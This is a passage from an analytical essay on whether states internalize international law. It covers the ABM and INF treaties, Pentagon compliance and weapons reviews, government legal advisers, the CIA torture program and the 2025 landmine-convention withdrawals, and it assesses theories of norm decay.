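His administration also took the treaty seriously while it was in force. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed several tests in which radars, including one on a ship, would have tracked long-range missiles, because the tests might have violated the treaty. Rumsfeld had a motive to show that the treaty was hindering the program, so the postponement may have been partly for show. Even so, he chose to delay the tests rather than stretch the treaty's text, roughly as supporters of the narrow reading had wanted in 1985.

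The norm that survived was therefore that a president could not keep a treaty's benefits while quietly changing its meaning. The Senate had repeated its 1988 condition when approving later arms treaties. This rule about interpretation is now more firmly established than the limits on missile defense that gave rise to it. It also protects the Senate's own power, so the Senate has a reason to keep defending it whatever happens to a particular treaty.

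The condition did not stop presidents from leaving the treaty, so a president could end it with a letter but had to fight the Senate over its wording to test one kind of weapon. In early September 2001, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a requirement that Congress consent to tests that would break the treaty. After the attacks of September 11, the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, took the requirement out of the defense bill.

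The reasoning that Koh applied to 1985 and 1993 leads to an awkward conclusion here, that interest and politics made the difference. Between 1993 and 2001 the treaty's text stayed the same, the official reading stayed narrow, and the allies still mostly wanted to keep the treaty. But the party in the White House and officials' view of the threat changed, and Russia was too weak to make withdrawal dangerous. Russia responded to the withdrawal by declaring itself no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never taken effect, but it had already signed a new agreement with Bush to cut nuclear weapons.

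## What do government lawyers and compliance offices contribute?

The ABM Treaty seems to have most strongly constrained the officials who planned early SDI research and wrote the reports to Congress. Koh's theory depends heavily on such officials, because they are supposed to keep applying a rule when no senator or ally is paying attention.

Government lawyers' main tool is clearance, a requirement that one office get another's agreement before it acts. In *International Law in Crisis*, Scharf (2009) writes that virtually no major foreign policy decision at the US State Department could go ahead without clearance from the Office of the Legal Adviser, which had more than 170 lawyers. The office also sent a lawyer with every delegation to an international negotiation. In *The Secret Life of International Law*, Daniel Bethlehem, the chief legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office until 2011,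 counts only about 40 lawyers there in an organization of 14,000. But he points out that they work across all regions and themes, while most policy teams handle only one. The lawyers are therefore well placed to notice when one team is about to contradict what another has promised.

### A grenade goes through review

Suppose a US Army program office wants to test a new grenade that drives people out of a building with a foul smell. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids developing weapons from chemicals that kill, injure or temporarily incapacitate people. It makes an exception for law enforcement, including riot control, but prohibits soldiers from using riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare. Whether the Army may run the test therefore depends on what the chemical does to people and what the Army wants it for.

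The Department of Defense directive *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020) requires the Army to get clearance before taking any action, including research, that reasonably raises a question about compliance. If the Army isn't sure whether it needs clearance, it has to ask. It must also name a manager for each arms control treaty, so the program office would normally start by notifying that person.

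The request then goes to a compliance review group for the convention. A treaty manager chosen by the Pentagon's acquisition chief chairs the group. The policy office, the General Counsel and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff each provide a member. The Army can send someone to present its case.

The General Counsel, the department's chief civilian lawyer, interprets the treaty. The lawyers would want to know whether the grenade's smell merely disgusts people or disables them, how quickly the effects wear off, and who will carry the grenade. They might find that the Army can test a grenade meant for controlling riots at its own bases, but not one meant for clearing enemy bunkers.

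The chair sends the acquisition chief a recommendation, a written explanation of why the test complies, and any separate views from parts of the department with a stake in it. If the acquisition chief agrees, they certify that the test is consistent with the treaty. If not, the program office has to change or abandon the test.

This procedure puts the burden on the people who want to act, and it raises the legal question before they have spent much money. It also leaves a written explanation that later officials can rely on or must argue against. But the lawyers only advise. The official who decides is also the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, and the whole process takes place inside the department.

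It also works only if the program office realizes there is a question to ask, which is one reason for training. The Department of the Air Force has turned the directive into a 57-page instruction for its own staff. A supplement to an earlier version, written for Global Strike Command, which runs bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, lists courses and computer-based lessons for treaty compliance officers (Air Force, 2019). Each service must also budget for compliance and report on it periodically. These arrangements give some people a career interest in the treaty, as China's new arms control posts did. The program manager's career usually depends more on delivering the weapon on time, so voluntary clearance probably wouldn't work. Compliance staff at an AI company would face the same conflict over release dates.

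### Can a soldier lawfully use it?

Even if the grenade passes its test, it needs a second review before the Army can issue it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it has reviewed its weapons since 1974.

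The arms control review covers whether the Army may carry out a particular activity, while the weapons review covers whether anyone could lawfully use the resulting weapon. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. In the United States, judge advocates, the uniformed lawyers of each service, do most of this work.

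Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons and doesn't require it to publish the result. Only a minority of the protocol's members are known to have a regular review procedure. A review can approve a weapon that most governments later reject. In 1988 US Army lawyers concluded that using lasers against enemy soldiers would be lawful even if it blinded them, and in 1995 governments adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind. Software is harder to review, because an update can change how a weapon behaves after the lawyers have approved it.

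### What advisers remember

These procedures show that lawyers see many decisions, but not that they change them. Most of what we know about their influence comes from interviews. *The Role of Legal Advisers in Ensuring that Foreign Policy Conforms* (Cassese, 1992) draws on interviews with present and former foreign ministers and their chief legal advisers. Including the ministers was a good idea because they know when they ignored advice and have less reason than the advisers to exaggerate the advisers' importance.

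Scharf asked about the hardest cases because he wanted to answer Eric Posner, a law professor who thinks most compliance is what Koh calls coincidence. In 2004 he and Paul Williams, another law professor, brought together eight former State Department legal advisers for a day, and two more later answered questions by email. Each of the eight described the role his office and international law had played in the three most important crises of his tenure, and the others questioned him. They also discussed whether an adviser must oppose a plainly illegal policy and whether colleagues treated the adviser's view as decisive.

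Scharf acknowledges the weaknesses of this evidence. The advisers were speaking long after the events, so their memories may have been selective or self-serving. The evidence covers only the crises they chose to discuss and the remarks he chose to quote. Lawyers elsewhere in the government sometimes mattered more than the advisers did. Both organizers had worked in the office, so few participants had much reason to call it unimportant.

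In a 2010 speech to the American Society of International Law, Koh, who was legal adviser from 2009 to 2013, described four roles in his job: counselor, conscience of the government on international law, defender of American interests, and public spokesman for why international law matters. He added that an adviser should warn against policies that are "lawful but awful". The speech is better evidence of the office's purpose than of its results. An adviser also can't always be both conscience and defender, and in the same speech Koh defended the legality of American drone strikes.

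Insiders can also disagree about whether law mattered. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, later argued that law had helped lead the government to choose a naval quarantine backed by the Organization of American States over an air strike. Dean Acheson, a lawyer and former secretary of state who had advised President Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, said in 1963 that the quarantine was not a legal issue.

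Testimony like this is fairly reliable on whether an adviser gave advice and to whom, especially if documents confirm it, but much less reliable on whether the advice changed the decision. It deserves more weight when it goes against the speaker's interest, as when a lawyer admits to being ignored or a minister admits to giving way.

Documents from the time are better evidence of government lawyers' influence. In January 2003 Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's legal adviser, warned Foreign Secretary Jack Straw that invading Iraq without the Security Council's authority would be illegal. Straw wrote back that he noted the advice but did not accept it. On March 7 the attorney general told the prime minister that a "reasonable case" could be made for war without a further resolution, though getting one would be safer. The head of the armed forces then asked for a clear statement that the war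 would be lawful. On March 17 the attorney general gave Parliament one that left out his earlier doubts. Wood's deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, resigned. The government went to war against Wood's advice even though he held a senior post, had early access and gave a clear opinion.

### Lawyers who supply permission

The head of the armed forces needed a legal opinion so that the war could go ahead. Critics think government lawyers' usual function is to supply such opinions. A favorable opinion protects the officials who rely on it and gives the government a public justification, and a leader who dislikes one lawyer's answer can often find another lawyer. Sofaer was the State Department's legal adviser when he defended the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, and Justice Department lawyers wrote the memoranda that permitted torture after 2001.

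Koh has faced the same criticism. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally requires a president to end American involvement in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves it. In 2011 the Pentagon's general counsel and the acting head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thought the resolution covered the air campaign in Libya. Koh and the White House counsel thought the operations were too limited to count as hostilities. President Obama took their view, and Koh defended it before the Senate. The rule was domestic, but the episode shows how a legal adviser who believes strongly in obeying the law can help a president avoid a legal limit.

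Nuñez-Mietz (2016), in *Lawyering compliance with international law*, explains how lawyers can restrain a government that nobody has persuaded or threatened. If officials have to get legal advice before they act, an illegal policy may fail because it is hard to get through legal review. He tests this on the American interrogation program of 2001 to 2005, which at first violated international standards and later moved toward compliance. But lawyers approved the program at the start, so requiring legal advice does not by itself ensure compliance.

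Government lawyers' usefulness depends partly on whether they can safely give unwelcome answers. Federal law forbids Defense Department officials to interfere with judge advocates' independent advice. Lawyers also need to hear about plans early, because once troops are moving, they can do little except justify or obstruct the plan. West (2026), in *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers*, a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy, notes that several of the services' top lawyers warned against torture after 2001. But they held two-star rank, and some meetings were only for three- and four-star officers. At others, a defense official recalled, a two-star officer sat "against the wall". In 2008, Congress raised these lawyers to three stars so that they could take part before leaders had decided.

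Having several legal offices can strengthen or weaken legal restraints on a leader. It allowed military lawyers to challenge the Justice Department over interrogation, but it also gave Obama a choice of opinions on Libya. Having several offices probably restrains a leader most when one of them can't be left out, or when its dissent reaches someone outside the executive branch. Disclosure helps for the same reason. Nunn could attack the broad reading of the ABM Treaty because he had seen the negotiating record. The British Parliament voted for war without seeing the attorney general's advice of March 7, which remained secret until 2005.

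### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed top military lawyers, saying they had been "roadblocks" to the president's orders. According to Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026), he fired the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force legal corps. West counts only the Army and Air Force heads, because the Navy's chief lawyer had retired early and an acting successor was in place.

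The new chiefs have two stars. Congress had dropped the three-star requirement in a defense law for 2017, but the services kept to it by custom until one round of appointments ended the practice in 2025. The new Air Force chief, Christopher Eason, came from the National Guard. Savage (2026), in *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions*, reports that every earlier holder of the post had risen as an active-duty military lawyer. Congress responded by requiring the secretary to explain any such removal within five days after it takes effect, which is too late to prevent it.

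Hegseth kept the corps and its uniformed staff. By late 2025 the Air Force had 1,236 judge advocates, nine more than the year before, and the Navy had slightly more too, though both had lost civilian staff. But he authorized up to 600 judge advocates to work as temporary immigration judges and sent dozens more to prosecute civilians. One of those prosecutors received nearly 130 cases in a month, and a federal judge held him in contempt over the government's failure to obey court orders. In June 2026 Republican lawmakers removed a proposed limit on such assignments (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). Two weeks later, Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, reported on a Senate measure that would require an investigation.

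In March 2026 Hegseth ordered a review of how military and civilian lawyers divide their work. Some military lawyers feared that it would shift decisions to political appointees. The order, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), is milder than they feared. It leaves the law of war with uniformed lawyers, requires the services to preserve their independence and allows them to be considered again for three-star rank. It also puts each lawyer's legal work under the direction of a senior lawyer. This may protect a junior lawyer from an angry commander, but the senior lawyer still serves under a secretary who has already dismissed people in that position.

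In May, Hegseth set up a permanent panel to review the military legal system, after dismantling one that Congress had created. In Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026), Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer and a critic of the administration, said serving lawyers had told him that nobody asked for their views on the war with Iran or the strikes on suspected drug boats. By their account, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote most of the opinions and handed them down to be carried out. This is secondhand, but it fits the administration's 2025 order centralizing legal interpretation. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reports that the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs left almost a year early, but this is weaker evidence because he gave family reasons.

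Besides changing staff, Eason withdrew all of his office's earlier policy memoranda and legal opinions, which went back 55 years, effective September 1, 2026. Air Force lawyers received internal instructions not to cite or rely on them as precedent. A spokesman said that many rested on outdated law, but that they could still serve as persuasive authority. Most seem to have concerned matters such as promotions and discharges, and Savage was told that they had never been binding, so the practical effect may be small. Even so, one official withdrew half a century of advice without new legislation.

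The changes affect weapons reviews more directly than arms control reviews. Judge advocates do most of the weapons reviews, so a chief who fears dismissal could influence them. The legal member of an arms control review group comes from the General Counsel's office, which a political appointee already ran. None of Hegseth's measures targeted those groups, though the deputy secretary could replace the directive that governs them by signing a new one, as a predecessor did in 2020. The administration may also have had little reason to change them, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

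## When do internalized norms give way to security pressure?

In 2001, few international rules were more firmly built into a country's law than the ban on torture was in the United States. The country had helped draft the UN Convention against Torture, signed it in 1988 and completed ratification in 1994. Congress had made torture by officials abroad a felony. In its interrogation manual, the Army forbade torture and taught soldiers that force produces unreliable answers. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019) note in *Breaking the Ban* that senior American policymakers did not openly defend torture before 2002, and that in 1999 the United States told the UN's Committee against Torture that no exceptional circumstances could justify it.

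The ban's one weak point was the United States' own reading of the word "torture", which it attached when it ratified the convention. According to *Contestation from within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024), that reading depended mainly on how severe the pain was and less on why an official inflicted it.

### Permission from the Justice Department

In February 2002 President Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not protect members of al-Qaeda. On August 1 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding, issued a memorandum on the torture statute. It concluded that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death, and that the president, as commander in chief, could override the statute. A second memorandum that day approved ten interrogation techniques, including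 waterboarding, for use on a prisoner, Abu Zubaydah.

Officials who had stopped caring about the ban would not have needed these opinions. The CIA secretly used rough methods during the Cold War, whereas *The lawyers' war* describes how officials after 2001 built an explicit legal framework for theirs. So the norm still had some force, but the legal process that was supposed to apply it was now applying an exception. The bureaucratic habit that Koh relies on can also lead officials to follow a bad interpretation, because an interrogator with an approved list of techniques has been told that they are lawful.

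The CIA had no interrogation program ready. It hired two psychologists who had never conducted an interrogation but had worked in a military course that prepares American troops to withstand torture. They adapted the course's methods for use on prisoners. From August 4 to August 21, 2002, interrogators used these methods on Abu Zubaydah around the clock.

The Senate Intelligence Committee later reviewed 6.3 million pages of CIA records. Its chair, Dianne Feinstein, presented the findings in a speech printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (2014). The CIA had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of whom did not meet its own standard for detention. Lesch and colleagues put the number who underwent the techniques at 39. Interrogators kept one prisoner awake for up to 180 hours. Another apparently died of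 cold after guards left him mostly naked and chained to a concrete floor. The CIA had cited 20 cases in which it said the techniques had stopped a plot or caught a terrorist, but the committee found that the evidence supported none of these claims. The CIA disputed this. The committee conducted no interviews of its own because of a parallel criminal investigation, but it had records of earlier ones.

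Secrecy kept many people who might have defended the ban from learning about the program. The CIA at first told neither the secretary of defense nor Secretary of State Colin Powell, who, according to an internal email, would "blow his stack". The full Intelligence Committee did not hear about the techniques until September 2006. CIA records suggest that Bush himself did not learn the details until April 2006, although he later wrote that he had approved the techniques. The CIA also assured the Justice Department that interrogators would start with the mildest methods and avoid excessive repetition, but it routinely broke those assurances, so the program the lawyers had approved differed from the real one. Some CIA officers at the prisons wanted to stop, but headquarters overruled them.

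### Objections and reversals

The Pentagon had its own program at Guantánamo Bay, where more people could see it. Naval investigators reported abuse to Alberto Mora, the Navy's chief civilian lawyer. In January 2003 he threatened to put his objections in a signed memorandum, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld withdrew his approval of the harshest techniques the same day. Rumsfeld then set up a working group, and the senior uniformed lawyers of all the services warned it that some of the proposed methods broke military law and could expose captured Americans to the same treatment. The Justice Department sent the group an opinion much like the one it had given the CIA, and the final report followed that opinion. The Pentagon finished the report without telling the lawyers who had objected.

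Military lawyers probably resisted more than CIA lawyers did because they had spent their careers teaching the Geneva Conventions, and because their own troops could be captured. But military training did not always prevent abuse. The photographs that made American abuse public in April 2004 came from Abu Ghraib, an Army-run prison in Iraq.

The reversal took years. In June 2004 Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, withdrew the August 2002 memorandum on the torture statute. In May 2005, after he had left, the office approved most of the interrogation techniques again. That December Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of any prisoner in American custody and limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army manual. The act also gave officials a legal defense for what they had already done, which Schmidt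 and Sikkink call retroactive immunity. They write that the CIA kept torturing prisoners until late 2007.

In 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama ordered every agency to follow the Army's interrogation manual and told officials not to rely on the Bush administration's legal opinions on interrogation. A later president could easily have revoked that order, but in 2015 Congress required all agencies by law to follow the manual, including the CIA. American law is therefore stricter on interrogation now than it was in 2001.

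Nobody who designed or approved the CIA's detention and interrogation program has stood trial in the United States. John Durham, a federal prosecutor, examined the CIA's treatment of about 100 detainees. In 2012 he closed his last two cases, both deaths in custody, without charges. Courts-martial convicted low-ranking soldiers from Abu Ghraib. The only successful criminal prosecution of American officials over the CIA's prisoner transfers was in Italy, where a court in 2009 convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, of kidnapping a man from a Milan street. In 2018 Gina Haspel, who had overseen a secret prison, became director of the CIA.

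### What survived

The ban on torture survived well as a rule of international law. Membership of the torture convention rose from just over 120 states in 2000 to 173 in 2023. Schmidt and Sikkink searched leaked American diplomatic cables for other governments' reactions and found none that welcomed torture or declared the norm dead. Norway formally protested. Worries about what would happen to prisoners delayed a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan for more than two years. Even China and Syria, whose own police tortured people, accused Washington of hypocrisy and so treated the rule as valid.

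Schmidt and Sikkink used a scale based on annual human rights reports and found that torture worldwide had stayed roughly level since 2000. But it grew worse in the 40 countries that had actively helped the CIA, compared with countries that had stayed out, although the two groups had been similar before 2001. The democracies among the 40 did not get worse. Schmidt and Sikkink think that working with the CIA led the undemocratic governments to believe torture would be tolerated. That is plausible, but governments that helped may also have faced more terrorism at home, which could have led to more torture without any American example.

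They also found that governments resisted most where officials expected courts or voters to hold them responsible. An Irish official warned that Ireland itself might be in breach if a plane carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport. Fear of liability is closer to what Koh calls compliance than to obedience, so part of what looks like a deeply held norm in Europe may have been the result of good enforcement.

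Brunnée and Toope described the ban on torture as "rhetorically strong but practically weak", and Schmidt and Sikkink largely agree. Foreign governments and courts upheld the ban against the American challenge, as Brunnée and Toope's theory requires. So did the Committee against Torture, which rejected the American arguments in 2006 and told the United States to give up waterboarding. American challenges to the norm had almost disappeared by 2008, and Lesch and colleagues think the committee helped because it gave the United States a hearing on equal terms. But the Supreme Court had also ruled against the administration in 2006, and Democrats had won Congress that fall, so it is hard to isolate the committee's effect. Brunnée and Toope's theory also requires officials to apply the rule, and foreign protest could not make up for the American decision not to prosecute.

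The American public became more tolerant of torture even as the law became stricter. A response to Christopher Kutz's *How Norms Die* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2014) reports his view that the American norm against torture was probably dead, and names opinion polls as the best evidence. Donald Trump then campaigned on bringing back methods worse than waterboarding. He had not done so by 2019, and Schmidt and Sikkink think this was largely because the military and the foreign policy establishment pushed back. If they are right, officials and statutes kept the rule in place after much of the public had stopped supporting it.

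### The INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. The inspections ended in 2001.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. The treaty let either side test a sea- or air-launched missile from a fixed launcher on land. According to American intelligence, Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range forbidden for land-based missiles, then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to a permitted range. Together the tests let Russia develop a mobile land-based missile that the treaty banned.

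For years Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant. They then acknowledged the 9M729 but denied that it broke the treaty, and in January 2019 they displayed its launch canister and gave its maximum range as 480 kilometers. They also made charges against the United States, the most serious being that its missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States published little of its evidence, but the NATO allies endorsed its finding in December 2018. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had been firing 9M729s at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometers, which, if true, means the range Russia gave was false.

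The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and it left on August 2. Later that month it test-fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from land, using a launcher of the same family as those at the US missile defense site in Romania. The Pentagon said the Romanian site was not equipped to fire Tomahawks, but the test made Russia's complaint about the site look less far-fetched.

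China had never joined the INF Treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. The Trump administration cited China as well as Russia when it decided to leave, so Russia's violation cannot fully explain the withdrawal. Russia had complained about its neighbors' missiles more than a decade earlier. In 2007 it joined the United States in proposing that other countries accept the ban, but none of the countries that mattered did.

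Russia probably never internalized the norm. Soviet officers resented the treaty from the start, partly because Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed to scrap a missile that they said flew only 400 kilometers. By 2007, President Putin and his ministers were openly calling the treaty a bad bargain. No Russian legislator could demand the secret record and threaten the budget, as Sam Nunn did with the ABM Treaty. Still, Russia seems to have kept the treaty for about two decades. It gave its Iskander missile an official range just under the limit, and it took trouble to make the 9M729 tests look legal. In Koh's terms this was conformity or compliance, since a government that hides a breach fears the consequences of discovery but has not necessarily accepted the rule.

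The norm behind the treaty also had less moral force than the one behind the torture convention. Hardly anyone thinks a missile that flies 600 kilometers is wrong in itself. Each side accepted the limit because the other did, so once one side no longer accepted it, the other had little reason to keep it.

### Landmines on Russia's border

Campaigners for the 1997 landmine convention persuaded much of the world that antipersonnel mines were inhumane, so the treaty was meant to rest on moral conviction as well as a bargain between states. Russia never joined, and it has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the convention, and Finland followed in April. Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to withdraw, and Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15. The Baltic withdrawals took effect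 in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

These governments followed the convention's withdrawal procedure, which requires a departing state to explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council and then wait six months. If the state is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not leave, so in July 2025 it announced that it was "suspending" the convention. The text does not provide for suspension, and other members objected. The wartime rule is meant to stop governments from dropping the ban when mines are most tempting, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

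These countries may not have accepted the landmine ban equally deeply. Finland had long argued that mines suited a small army with a long border, and it joined only in 2012, after which it destroyed about a million mines. Poland ratified later the same year. The Baltic states had belonged for about two decades, so they are better evidence that a humanitarian rule can give way after years of full membership.

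Norway, like Finland, borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the mine ban convention. Its government argued that the stigma against mines was worth protecting. Norway had hosted the conference that adopted the convention's text, and its officials and aid groups had worked on the issue ever since. But its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's and lies in the far north, so commitment to the norm may not fully explain why Norway stayed.

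None of the five governments tried to redefine "mine" or claimed that the rule had never bound them. They promised to keep protecting civilians under the rest of humanitarian law. Estonia's defense minister said his country had no plans to stockpile or use the weapons, but Poland announced in December 2025 that it would manufacture them. The treaty's meaning has not changed for the roughly 160 states that remain bound by it.

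### How norms decay

Political scientists were slow to study cases like these. The standard model, by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, follows a norm from campaigners to a tipping point, when roughly a third of states have accepted it, and then to internalization, when people stop debating it. The model ends there, and McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, extended it to explain how an internalized norm can lose acceptance. In his account, revisionists inside a government reframe a forbidden practice as a necessary one. If enough people come to accept this reframing, the norm suffers a crisis of legitimacy in that country, and further violations by liberal states could spread the crisis abroad.

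McKeown compared the Bush administration's tactics to those of the landmine campaign. The campaigners had turned a security question into a humanitarian one, and the administration did the reverse. The comparison fits the memoranda well. However, the political scientist Charli Carpenter objected in *death to norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012) that McKeown relied too much on the apathy of the American public and had little evidence about how other states reacted. Later evidence from the cables supports her.

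Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, argue that challengers can destroy or narrow a norm only if they are stronger than its defenders. In that case, they argue, a precise norm in a changing environment will die, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in a stable environment will only narrow. This fits the INF Treaty, which set its limits in kilometers and whose environment had changed with China's missiles. Whether the argument fits the other cases depends on how one measures strength. The United States was the most powerful country but still failed to change the torture ban for others. The five states that left the landmine convention are weak compared with its remaining members, but that did not matter because each needed only its own parliament's consent to leave.

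Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that the idea of norm death is misleading. Norms belong to larger structures of rules, they say, which help them survive even a great deal of non-compliance, and they usually become obsolete, change, or are replaced. Torture is one of their cases, and the ban on it was hard to isolate because of its connections to humanitarian and criminal law. But they define death as ceasing to exist in any form, which almost nothing does. A norm may therefore survive by their definition while giving little protection to prisoners or to civilians in minefields.

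### Application or validity?

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish two kinds of dispute. In a dispute over application, governments ask whether a norm covers a particular situation and what it requires there. Such disputes are normal and can strengthen the norm by clarifying it. In a dispute over validity, governments ask whether anyone should have to follow the norm at all. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect this kind to weaken the norm, because people eventually stop treating violations as violations.

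Their main example of a weakening norm was the moratorium on commercial whaling, where they saw the dispute shifting from how the norm applied to whether it was valid. Six years later Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling. This supports the theory, since they had described the shift before Japan left, although the moratorium still binds the remaining members. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from six cases, including privateering and the slave trade.

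| | What governments argued | Kind of dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Torture** | The techniques were not torture, and the president could override the ban anyway | Application in public, validity in secret | Other states rejected the argument, and Washington restored the ban |
| **INF Treaty** | Russia said its missile was within the limit. The United States said Russia had cheated and China was not bound | Mainly application, with growing doubts about validity on both sides | The treaty ended |
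| **Landmines** | Countries facing Russia need mines to defend themselves | Validity, openly, but only for states under threat | Five states left and about 160 stayed |

The distinction between contesting a norm's application and contesting its validity is least useful when governments are not candid. Schmidt and Sikkink call the American conduct "covert validity contestation" because the ban on torture allows no exceptions and the memoranda in effect created one. An observer in 2003 who had only the public statements would have seen an ordinary argument about definitions. Russia's public argument was also about application, so under the theory it should have done little harm. The dispute ended the treaty because the two sides could not settle the facts. There had been no inspections since 2001, and the treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without result.

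The landmine case fits better, since the five governments rejected the ban for themselves and ended it in their own countries. Their example could weaken the ban elsewhere, depending on how many other states decide that they are threatened too.

### What the cases have in common

Leaders cited a grave danger in all three cases. American officials expected more mass killings after September 11, and the states on Russia's border feared for their independence. The concern behind the INF withdrawal was milder, mostly about falling behind Russia and China. A sense of existential threat is therefore a common cause of retreat but not a necessary one, and Norway's decision suggests that it is not sufficient either.

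In each case, the government under pressure faced a rival that was not following the rule. Al-Qaeda ignored the laws of war, China had never signed the INF Treaty, and Russia had never signed the landmine convention. Only Russia's missile, which broke the INF Treaty, was strictly a treaty violation. Having such a rival seems to matter most for weapons rules, where restraint can mean losing a war. The torture ban does not depend on reciprocity in the same way, which may be one reason it recovered.

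The CIA program and Russia's missile tests depended on secrecy, but the landmine withdrawals were made openly. Governments seem to need secrecy when they want to break a rule and keep its benefits. Carpenter drew an uncomfortable conclusion from McKeown's argument: a norm may be weakened less when a government breaks it quietly than when it openly claims the right to. The American case gives this conclusion some support internationally, because official denials left the rule's wording intact. But within the United States, secrecy let the abuse continue for years, and it ended only after leaks, court rulings and investigations.

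The number of domestic defenders who could influence the decision best distinguishes the outcomes. Russia had almost none, and Finland and Poland had too few to affect the votes. Many people in the United States objected to torture, but the CIA and the Justice Department kept most of them away from the decisions until 2004. The policy began to change once Congress, the courts and the press knew about the program. Three cases can't prove the point, and the argument is partly circular, because a country with many defenders of a norm has also internalized it.

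Several conditions did not have the effects the theories predict. The INF and landmine rules were very precise, so vague wording did not cause the failures. Democracies wrote the torture memoranda and held the landmine votes, so democracy did not prevent them. The torture ban survived unpunished violation, which Panke and Petersohn had earlier treated as the trigger for decay, even in the United States, where Congress tightened the law after prosecutors had closed their cases.

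## Is internalization anything more than state interest?

Governments backed away from the torture ban, the INF Treaty and the landmine convention when they decided that keeping them had become dangerous, as people who explain treaties by state interest would have expected. In their view, a government keeps a rule while the rule suits it, and "internalization" is a name for the habits of governments that have not yet had a reason to stop. Realists have long thought roughly this. If law changes nothing, there is little point in studying whether states keep it, and Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, writes that realists' dominance after the Second World War pushed research on compliance to the margins.

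### Haydn instead of Mahler

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses a story about school orchestras to explain why high compliance may mean little. A school board member wants to know whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has hurt the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes and finds equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that lost rehearsals may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn, so she can't judge the effect of the cut by counting mistakes unless she knows how hard the music was.

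States choose their treaties much as orchestras choose their music. The article measures a treaty's difficulty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. In the article's simple model, two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each would gain most if only the other made the cut, so the deal holds only if each expects that cheating would lead the other to restore high tariffs for long enough to cancel the gain. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment protects a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements need heavier penalties wherever each side gains by cheating.

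Much of the arms control record fits the state-interest explanation. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of launchers for land-based long-range missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had started. SALT II, the 1979 agreement that Reagan later abandoned, let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads rise by 40 percent. Each side's total of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles the agreement allowed on bombers, could grow by 50 to 70 percent.

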